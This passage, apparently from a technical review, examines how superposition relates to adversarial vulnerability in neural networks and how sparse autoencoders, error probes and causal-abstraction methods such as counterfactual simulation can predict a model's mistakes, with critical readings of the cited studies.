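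A learned feature's direction has a length of about 1, and an ignored feature's has a length of about 0. The sum of the squared weights in $W$ is therefore roughly the number of features the network has learned, and dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the number of features per dimension.

The researchers then attacked the networks by altering inputs by up to 10% of the average input's Euclidean norm. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks directly from the weights because ordinary attacks rely on gradients, and most ReLUs output zero and have no gradient when inputs are very sparse.

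This correlation could have another cause, because the researchers controlled superposition by making the features sparser, which also changed the inputs they attacked. Gorton and Lewis address this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and added a little noise to the inputs so that a gradient attack would work. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. They argue that sparser inputs alone should make a network harder to attack because fewer ReLUs are active, so the change in inputs would hide the correlation rather than create it.

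Their better evidence comes from adversarial training, which let them compare networks trained on equally sparse features. The adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In these toy models, then, superposition and robustness seem to affect each other.

The number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it also matters which features overlap and by how much. In the networks they examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training as with it.

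Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this result with the idea that adversarial training discourages non-robust features. He made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. After adversarial training, the networks ignored exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. After ordinary training, they ignored none at the two sparsest levels.

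The attack's size limit made this outcome nearly inevitable. The limit was 10% of the average input's size, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. With these settings, the limit was roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and a network would gain very little from storing such features. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by making a network drop features, but it does not show that the non-robust patterns in photographs behave like these weak features.

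### Does overlap predict what an attack looks like?

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that has to classify inputs instead of reconstructing them. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The input passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes have to overlap. Because the rule that determines the correct class is known, the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

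If $E$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class, the best attack of a given Euclidean size is proportional to

$$E^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

The attacker changes each input number according to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes. When the inputs' directions overlap, the changed inputs can include evidence for unrelated classes.

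PGD attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction given by this formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match is less impressive than it sounds because the networks are linear, so the gradient that PGD follows is built from the same terms as the formula, whether or not features overlap.

When the input numbers were unrelated to each other, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When the inputs were correlated so that the classes had a natural circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This suggests that attacks often transfer between networks because the networks learned their arrangement of features from similar data.

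When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer overlapped and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. But a network with that many dimensions can follow the rule exactly, so there are no mistakes for an attacker to find. A real image classifier will still make mistakes even if none of its features overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. They treated each class as a feature, since its direction can be read from the last layer's weights. For every successful attack, they compared the changes in the scores of all the uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps. For instance, an attack that made one network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

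| Dimensions before the output | Accuracy on clean images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Overlap predicts the side effects of an attack well when the layer is very narrow. Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because with only two dimensions, a push towards "car" largely determines what happens to the other eight classes. In an ordinary transformer with 384 dimensions and light weight decay, the correlation between overlap and side effects was only 0.14. Stronger weight decay confined most of the variation in activations to six dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

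The overlap between classes helps explain the form an attack takes in these networks, but it doesn't predict which network is easiest to attack. The average overlap fell by four-fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest, yet Shi and colleagues note that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. If overlap predicted robustness, the networks with wider layers should have been much more robust. Overlap in earlier layers might predict robustness, but the feature directions there are unknown.

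### Looking for hidden features with sparse autoencoders

The most common way to estimate unknown feature directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to describe the activations of the first. It turns a layer's activations $a$ into a longer list of numbers, $z$, and uses $z$ to reconstruct them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b), \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - a'\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

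The entries of $z$ are called latents, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a latent's direction in activation space. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second adds up the latents' values, so minimizing it pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The triangle shows why the second part is needed. Its three directions sum to zero, so latents of (0.8, 0, 0) and (1.8, 1, 1) describe the same point in the plane. The penalty is 0.8 for the first description and 3.8 for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature.

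If the features are sparse, the autoencoder's latents may match them. Researchers usually check this by looking at which inputs activate a latent, or by changing the latent's value and observing the effect on the network's output. A good score is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Shi and colleagues report that on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones.

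Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition in four versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained to resist adversarial attacks of increasing size. They fixed the number of active latents in each autoencoder at 8, 16 or 32. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that robust networks have less superposition, since activations with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct. They say they know of no other explanation.

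Another possible explanation is that adversarial training might make activations vary in only a few directions. Such activations are also easy to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap, so reconstruction error alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Gorton and Lewis could show that robust training affects their stand-in for superposition, but not that superposition affects robustness, because there is no established way to change superposition in a real network without changing anything else.

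They also counted active latents on clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, a PGD attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A one-step attack, which is usually less successful, raised it only to 128. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might use more latents for any unfamiliar input, so a fair comparison would include random noise that disturbs the activations as much as PGD does.

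### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer represents. Simply counting the latents would give too much weight to those that are almost never active. They instead calculate $p_i$, latent $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, and use the entropy of these shares to get the number of effective features, $F$:

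$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, so $\psi$ is the number of effective features per neuron. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If their shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, they count as about 3.3. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ would be about 1.65. A value above 1 is taken as a sign of superposition.

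The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The counts from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with counts made directly from the toy models' weights. The count depends on the autoencoder's settings, though. When the sparsity penalty was weak, larger autoencoders kept finding more features, apparently by splitting one feature into several. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

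Experiments contradicted the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The effect depended on task difficulty and network size. In networks trained to distinguish two classes of digits or clothing, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. On digits, networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers increased up to fourfold.

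Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust to attacks by adding defensive features, while one with little spare capacity has to drop features. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since with three classes, mild adversarial training tended to add features and stronger training tended to remove them. Their statistical analysis combines measurements on clean and attacked images. Because attacks can activate extra latents, some of the apparent gain in features may come from the attacked images rather than from a change in the network.

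These results contradict only a simple version of the claim that superposition causes vulnerability, although the paper presents them as contradicting the claim itself. $F$ measures how evenly a network spreads its activation over the latents, not the angles between their directions. A network could gain features and still become more robust if the features were arranged to interfere less. A layer with 500 neurons and 300 effective features has a $\psi$ of 0.6, but some of those features may still overlap heavily.

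This might also explain why the two studies of ResNet18 seem to disagree. One measured reconstruction error and the other measured effective features, and a network's reconstruction error could fall while its number of effective features rises. Another possible explanation is that the networks were trained on different tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so by Bereska and colleagues' reasoning, a network trained on it should have less room to add features than one trained on CIFAR-10. Applying both measures to the same networks would show which explanation is right.

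### Other causes of adversarial examples

Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The fragile classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task needs only one feature, the average of many weakly predictive inputs, so no features overlap. It fails because many tiny input changes add up, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

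The relationship with non-robust features is less clear, and some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "feature". Under Ilyas and colleagues' broad definition, a class score that picks up interference is itself a non-robust feature. Elhage and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for something like a curve or a floppy ear, to which a large enough network would devote a neuron.

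The two accounts of where the weakness comes from make different predictions. If it comes from fragile patterns in the data, a network that relies on them should be vulnerable however it stores them. If it comes from interference, the same feature should be safe when its direction is at right angles to the others and vulnerable when it overlaps with them. Stevinson and colleagues tried something like this in their synthetic task by forcing one class to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class. In a linear network, this result follows from the formula for the best attack, so a test in a network that classifies photographs would be more interesting.

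Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition explains six known facts about adversarial examples, including why they look like noise, why they transfer between networks and why robust training lowers accuracy. This range is evidence for the account, but the evidence is weaker because the facts were known beforehand and because non-robust features also explain transfer and the loss of accuracy. The account also has difficulty explaining why Ilyas and colleagues could successfully train networks on altered, wrongly labelled photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

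### Can overlap both predict and explain?

Within the toy models, overlap comes closer than any of the earlier measurements to both predicting errors and explaining how they arise. The fog neuron's activation could predict errors without affecting them. In the triangle, the overlaps can be used to calculate the largest possible shift, identify which other inputs an attacker should change, and trace how those changes affect the reading. They can also be used to calculate in advance how rearranging the directions would change the network's vulnerability.

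No single quantity yet does this for trained networks. Reconstruction error, effective features per neuron and the overlap between classes are stand-ins that may give different results. To test any of them as a robustness signal, researchers would need to measure it in many networks and compare it with accuracy under attack, as Dong and colleagues did for coverage. The comparison would have to account for network size and task difficulty, since both affect how adversarial training changes the number of features. It should also include ordinary changes to the input, such as fog, because almost all of the evidence so far concerns attacks.

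To support the explanation, researchers would need to change the overlap directly. Bereska and colleagues suggest using a type of neuron designed to discourage superposition and then measuring robustness. Like the penalty on class selectivity, this would probably affect other things too, including accuracy. In a more targeted experiment, researchers would estimate the overlaps from a sparse autoencoder and use them to predict which latents an attack on a particular photograph will activate. They would then check whether holding those latents at their values for the unaltered photograph restores the correct answer.

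Even if that worked, it would explain the network's mistakes better than its successes. Overlap describes how one feature's value affects the value read for another. Two networks could store the same features with the same overlaps but combine them differently, so knowing the overlaps would not explain how either network classifies a photograph as showing a dog.

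## Predicting errors from probes and from causal variables

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover all the features in a layer, but someone still has to work out which of them affect the answer. A quicker way to predict mistakes is to train a probe to distinguish activations from right and wrong answers. A slower way is to identify the internal quantities a network uses for a task, then check whether it uses them normally on a new input. Researchers have tried both methods on language models, so we can ask whether knowing the mechanism improves the predictions.

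### Training a probe to recognise errors

To train an error probe, a researcher gives a language model a few thousand questions with known answers and marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong. For every question, the researcher also saves the activations at one layer. These usually come from the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The simplest probe gives each activation a weight and turns the total into a probability:

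$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \text{loss} = -\big[\,l\log p + (1-l)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $p$ is the predicted chance that the answer is right, and $l$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss and does not change the language model. If there were only two activations and training gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, an answer with activations (1.5, 0.5) would get a probability of 0.92. An answer with activations (0.2, 1.4) would get 0.27, so it would be the one to check.

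The obvious alternative to a probe is the model's own confidence, the probability it gave to the words it produced, which requires no training or extra computation. In a test on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of two measures based on the model's outputs. But the probe only matched a third measure, the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The paper describes such probes as useful within one dataset but not yet a safety check that works on another.

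### Probes on new data

Studies disagree about how well error probes carry over to new data. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on activations recorded from trivia questions before the model answered. The probes transferred to other datasets better than the alternatives tested, except on a set of arithmetic problems, where none of the methods could predict the model's mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, monitoring for misuse, and found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

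Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how probes are tested. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reviewed earlier papers and found no two that used the same combination of OOD datasets. Nearly half did not include a strong baseline based on the model's own confidence. The researchers therefore trained over 2,000 probes under common conditions, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe learned from 1,800 examples, which came from the test dataset itself, from a mixture of nine other datasets, or from sources progressively less similar to the test dataset. The tests covered question answering and summarisation.

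Their graders gave answers partial credit, so they could not use AUROC, which needs every answer to be right or wrong. They used the prediction–rejection ratio instead. This measure discards the most doubtful answers first and tracks the average quality of those that remain:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{signal}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under the resulting curve when answers are discarded using the signal, at random, or with perfect knowledge. If the three areas were 0.89, 0.80 and 0.95, the ratio would be 0.6. A useless signal scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets with short answers and three with long ones.

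| Signal | Trained on same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Final-layer probe, short answers | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Model's confidence, short answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Middle-layer probe, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
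| Model's confidence, long answers | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Confidence has the same score throughout a row because it requires no training. For short answers, the middle-layer probe beats confidence only when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Only one of the 11 methods in the main comparison beat confidence on short answers in any out-of-distribution (OOD) setting. It led by 0.02 and relied partly on confidence itself.

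Accuracy on the original dataset is a poor guide to which probe will transfer better between tasks. A probe that averaged activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. After training on a different task, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

Stacey and colleagues also looked at why the probes fail. They trained and tested a new linear probe on each kind of data separately, and these probes could still distinguish good answers from bad ones. So the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is more active when the answer to a trivia question is right, and the second is more active when a summary is right. A probe trained on trivia would use only the first neuron and fail on summaries, although a new probe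 trained on summaries would work well.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these probes find a single place where the model represents whether its answer is right. A probe could instead detect a familiar topic, an easy question or anything else that correlates with correct answers in its training data.

The size of the failure also depends on the grader. Most of the scores above are based on AlignScore, a program that checks whether an answer is consistent with a reference. When GPT-5 marked the long answers for both training and testing, the middle-layer probe scored 0.69 on familiar data and 0.46 after training on a different task, a much smaller drop than with AlignScore. A probe trained on GPT-5's marks but tested against AlignScore's scored −0.08 on long answers, even on familiar data. This suggests that, for long answers, a probe partly learns to predict a particular grader's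 marks.

Stacey and colleagues propose giving the probe less weight as an input's activations get further from the training data. Close to that data, their method weights the probe and the model's confidence equally, and beyond a certain distance it uses confidence alone. With short answers, this scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 after training on a different task. Because the method falls back on confidence when conditions are unfamiliar, it doesn't help with long answers, where confidence is useless.

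### A detector whose theory it does not need

Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, offers a theory of why activations predict errors. The paper treats the activations at five points in an image classifier, ResNet-50, as signals, like sound recordings, and breaks them into frequencies. Its theory is that mistakes disturb the smooth development of these frequencies from one layer to the next. It calls the change spectral drift:

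$$D_k = \lVert \mathcal{F}(A_k) - \mathcal{F}(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2$$

where $A_k$ is the activations at point $k$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the transform that extracts the frequencies. On CIFAR-10, average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. With 10,000 images, a difference of 1.9% is statistically significant, but it is tiny beside the variation within each group. If both groups were normally distributed, the reported effect size would give an AUROC of about 0.54 or 0.55.

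The full detector also uses wavelets, which describe patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network combines these features. The detector's average AUROC over three runs was 0.79 (0.909, 0.500 and 0.962), with the second run doing no better than chance. In the first run, removing the frequency transform raised the score to 0.958. The paper acknowledges that differences in training time might explain the increase, but the detector evidently doesn't need the frequency transform, which is the part the theory is about. Even the successful runs are evidence only that something in the activations is correlated with mistakes.

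### Probing for the answer itself

A probe can also read a quantity that the model needs for its task, rather than whether the answer is right. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), the quantity is a binding, a link between two words in the prompt. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, such as "pilot: clean", adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then repeats one of the nouns. The model has to produce the matching action. The pairs change randomly between prompts, so the model can't rely on facts it learned in training.

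The researchers trained a probe to name the correct action from the activations at the end of the prompt, and tested it on 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. They focused on prompts that the model got wrong. In the 14 models with enough mistakes to measure, the probe named the right action on about 32% of these prompts, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. A control made it unlikely that the probe was just picking a recent or prominent word. When the researchers changed only the final noun and left the pairs the same, the probe named the new noun's action about half the time on average, though the rate ranged from 11% to 98% across the 16 models.

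To turn this into a warning of errors, they combined the probe's confidence $q$ with whether it agreed with the model:

$$c = \begin{cases} +q & \text{if the probe and the model chose the same action} \\ -q & \text{if they chose different actions} \end{cases}$$

If the probe is 90% confident in "clean" and the model answers "sweep", the score is −0.9, which strongly suggests an error. On average, the AUROC of this score was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence predicted errors no better than the model's when it wasn't compared with the model's answer. This makes sense because a confident probe that contradicts the model suggests that the answer is wrong. The score's AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the model's output probabilities, and this difference could have been chance.

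The researchers then froze the probes of six models and tested them with new words, new distracting text, or a different amount of distracting text. In all 18 cases, the score still predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.100 on average. When they combined two changes, the score did better in five of the six models. These probes held up much better than Stacey and colleagues' did, but the test was easier because the model was doing the same task throughout. The researchers also left entropy, the strongest of the simple measures, out of the comparison under new conditions.

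A probe that names the right answer also suggests how to fix the wrong one. For each action, the researchers averaged the activations over training prompts to get a typical point, $\mu$. Whenever the probe chose action $\hat{c}$ and the model chose $e$, they moved the activations $h$ in the direction that leads from one typical point to the other:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{e}}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_{e}\rVert}$$

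With $\alpha = 0.5$, this change raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.2%. Depending on the model, the change corrected between 10% and 67% of mistakes, while a random change of the same size corrected between 2% and 18%. It also made some correct answers wrong, up to 36% of them, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right.

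This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, since it shows that activations in these directions affect the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally uses them to look up the binding. Pushing the activations from "sweep" towards "clean" might simply make the model more likely to output the word "clean". It also doesn't explain the original mistakes. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible reason, that the output becomes less sensitive to the binding when the model errs, and found that it does not.

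The repair may not work widely either. In a second set of experiments, which used a fixed layer, it corrected at most 19% of mistakes in four of the eight models. Ravulapalli and colleagues also mention studies by Roy and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues in which probes detected errors but interventions failed to correct them.

### Finding a causal variable

Causal abstraction sets a higher standard. It compares the network with a simple algorithm and looks for causal variables, which are parts of the network where a change affects the answer as the algorithm predicts.

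The price-range task, which comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), is a good example. A prompt asks, "Does the following item cost between \$2 and \$8? Item: \$5." One algorithm for this task makes two checks and answers "yes" only if both are true:

$$L = [\text{lower bound} < \text{price}], \qquad U = [\text{price} < \text{upper bound}], \qquad \text{answer} = L \wedge U$$

A network could give the same answers in another way, for instance by measuring how far the price is from the middle of the range. Its answers alone would not reveal which method it used. An interchange intervention can reveal this by copying part of the network's activations from one prompt (the source) into another (the base).

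| | Range and item | $L$ | $U$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | \$2 to \$8, item \$5 | True | True | Yes |
| Source | \$6 to \$9, item \$4 | False | True | No |

If a researcher has found the part that represents $L$, copying it from the source should change the base's answer to "no". Copying the part that represents $U$ should leave the answer at "yes", because $U$ is true in both prompts. The second prediction is important because if the researcher had instead found a part that stores the final answer, copying it would change "yes" to "no".

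A variable may be spread over many neurons, so copying a few neurons might not move it. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for directions in activation space instead. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are these directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the new activations are

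$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The first term keeps the base's activations except for the part along the chosen directions. The second term adds the source's part along those directions. For example, with two neurons and one direction, (0.6, 0.8), base activations of (1, 2) have a component of 2.2 along the direction, and source activations of (3, −1) have a component of 1.0. The new activations are (0.28, 1.04), which have the source's component of 1.0 along the direction and match the base's activations in the perpendicular direction.

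The search starts with arbitrary directions. For many pairs of prompts, it makes the swap, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the algorithm's answer, $y_{\text{cf}}$:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_{\text{network}}\big(y_{\text{cf},i} \mid \text{base}_i,\ r_{\text{new},i}\big)$$

It then adjusts $Q$ to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so training changes only which part of the activations is swapped. Researchers repeat the search at different layers and tokens and compare the results by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

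A high score on the pairs used in the search would be weak evidence, because the search chose the directions to produce those answers. The score also has to be high on new pairs. Even then, it supports the algorithm only for the kind of prompt tested.

### Counterfactual simulation on the price-range task

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses these variables to predict errors. It assumes that a model that usually answers correctly does so by a consistent method, so a new answer that did not come from that method is more likely to be wrong.

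They first ran the alignment search on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, using dollar-price prompts that the model had answered correctly. In the price-range task, they found both checks at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price, with $L$ around layers 8 to 10 and $U$ around layers 11 and 12. The correctly answered prompts then served as a verified set, in which the value of each check is known.

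Suppose the model now receives a prompt in pounds, "Does the following item cost between £3 and £9? Item: £5", and answers "yes". If it followed the algorithm, both checks must be true. Counterfactual simulation tests this as follows:

1. Save the parts of the new prompt's activations that should represent $L$ and $U$.
2. Take a verified prompt in which only $L$ is false, such as \$6 to \$9 with an item at \$4. The model's normal answer is "no". Replace its $L$ with the one from the new prompt. If that $L$ is true, the answer should become "yes".
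3. Take a verified prompt in which only $U$ is false, such as \$2 to \$4 with an item at \$7, and replace its $U$ in the same way. Again, the answer should become "yes".
4. Repeat this with many verified prompts and calculate how often the answer is the expected one.

If 18 of 20 swaps give the expected answer, the score is 0.9 and the "yes" is probably correct. If only 9 do, the model seems to have reached "yes" in some other way.

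Answers of "no" are less straightforward because only one check has to fail. Huang and colleagues noticed that when the price is below the range, the model seems to answer "no" without making the other check, so $U$ may have no meaningful value to copy.

In tasks with a single variable $V$ between the input and the answer, the expected answer is just the one the model gave to the new prompt. The score then estimates how strongly $V$ alone leads to that answer, whatever else is in the activations:

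$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

$B$ is the background, meaning everything in the activations outside $V$. Each verified prompt has a different background, and the average over these backgrounds replaces the new prompt's unusual one.

In this form, the method can catch mistakes that happen after the variable is computed but may miss those that happen before. Suppose the model misreads £5 as £50, which makes $U$ false, and answers "no". When a researcher copies this $U$ into verified prompts whose answer is "yes", the model's answers change to "no" as expected, so the wrong answer gets a high score. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected value to come from the prompt instead of the model's answer. That would catch the misreading, but it requires working out the true value of each check, and anyone who can do that already knows the right answer. The experiment tests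 the method but gives no reason to use it for the price-range task, which a one-line program would do better.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation has to run the model again for every verified prompt it uses. Value probing avoids this. On the verified set, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the value of a variable from the directions that the alignment search had found. For $L$, it learns to tell prompts in which the price is above the lower bound from prompts in which it is not. The score for a new prompt is the probability of the likeliest value:

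$$\text{score} = \max_i\, P(V = v_i \mid \text{activations})$$

If the classifier gives "true" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. If it gives 0.55 to "true" and 0.45 to "false", the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model has not clearly made the check. The classifier learns only from correct answers, whereas an ordinary error probe also has to be trained on mistakes.

Huang and colleagues expected low scores when activations fall between two values and when they are unlike anything in the verified set. The second expectation is doubtful when a variable has only two values, because a linear classifier becomes more confident as a point gets further from the boundary, however unusual the point is. The score is also just a probe's confidence in its reading of a task variable, which isn't compared with the model's answer. In the binding study, that signal was no better than the model's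 own confidence.

### Five tasks under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks. They changed each task in two ways that left the correct procedure the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

| Task | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is in a range | Another currency | Typing errors |
| Name the person mentioned only once in a sentence with a repeated name (indirect object identification) | Chinese names | Rephrased question |
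| Name a city's country | Japanese template | Examples in the prompt all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | Extra option, "The correct answer is A" |
| Follow an instruction not to identify passages from Harry Potter | Longer passages | Rephrased question |

Under the original conditions, an ordinary error probe on the last token of the prompt outperformed counterfactual simulation on the price-range task, Harry Potter and MMLU, with AUROCs of 0.955, 0.940 and 0.804. Simulation did much better on indirect object identification, with 0.999 against 0.822, and slightly better on cities.

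The overall result reversed when conditions changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The table gives AUROC for six of the settings. "Confidence" is the best of four versions, and the last three columns use the variables found by alignment search.

| Setting | Confidence | Error probe, last token | Error probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
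|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Repeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

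An ordinary probe failed most badly when the researchers rephrased the question about repeated names. The last-token probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. The original prompt ended with an opening quotation mark just before the name, while the new one ended with "Answer:". The last token therefore came at a different point in the task, which may be why the probe failed.

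Another experiment on cities made the change gradually. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country, which made the model more likely to name that country again. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence in its first few tokens predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.932 for Vietnam and 0.931 for Suriname, so its advantage over confidence was largest when the model made the most mistakes.

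Huang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. When they rephrased the question about names, an error probe on background activations scored 0.749, higher than the 0.665 scored by one on the causal variable. Li and colleagues also found attention patterns that predict behaviour on new data without causing it. In MMLU and Harry Potter, the alignment search located the causal variable at the last token, so the "causal" and "last-token" probes scored almost the same and we learn little from comparing them. The results support counterfactual simulation more clearly than causal features in general. Some of simulation's advantage may come from running the model repeatedly on familiar prompts, which none of the other methods do.

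### Knowing the algorithm in advance

The main limit on these methods is that someone has to propose the right algorithm before the search can start. Huang and colleagues took all their algorithms from earlier research. The search also assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in activation space, which isn't always true.

On MMLU, researchers know only part of the algorithm, because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format. The only variable available was the position of the chosen option, which leaves out how the model works out the answer. Under the original conditions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and simple confidence scored 0.810. With the extra option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence 0.770, a small gain for the additional work. Partial knowledge still helps somewhat here,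 but most questions people ask language models don't even share a format.

The compute needed for the extra runs is another obstacle. Huang and colleagues tried the city task on a model with 13 billion parameters, but not on one with 70 billion. On the 13-billion model, simulation scored 0.877 and confidence at most 0.649. They also seem to have chosen among layers partly by how well each predicted errors on validation data, which requires examples of mistakes even though simulation itself does not.

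Better causal explanations give better predictions of errors, but only up to a point. When Huang and colleagues compared many candidate locations for a variable, those with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had strong and predictable effects on the answer but were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the model computes these early quantities easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

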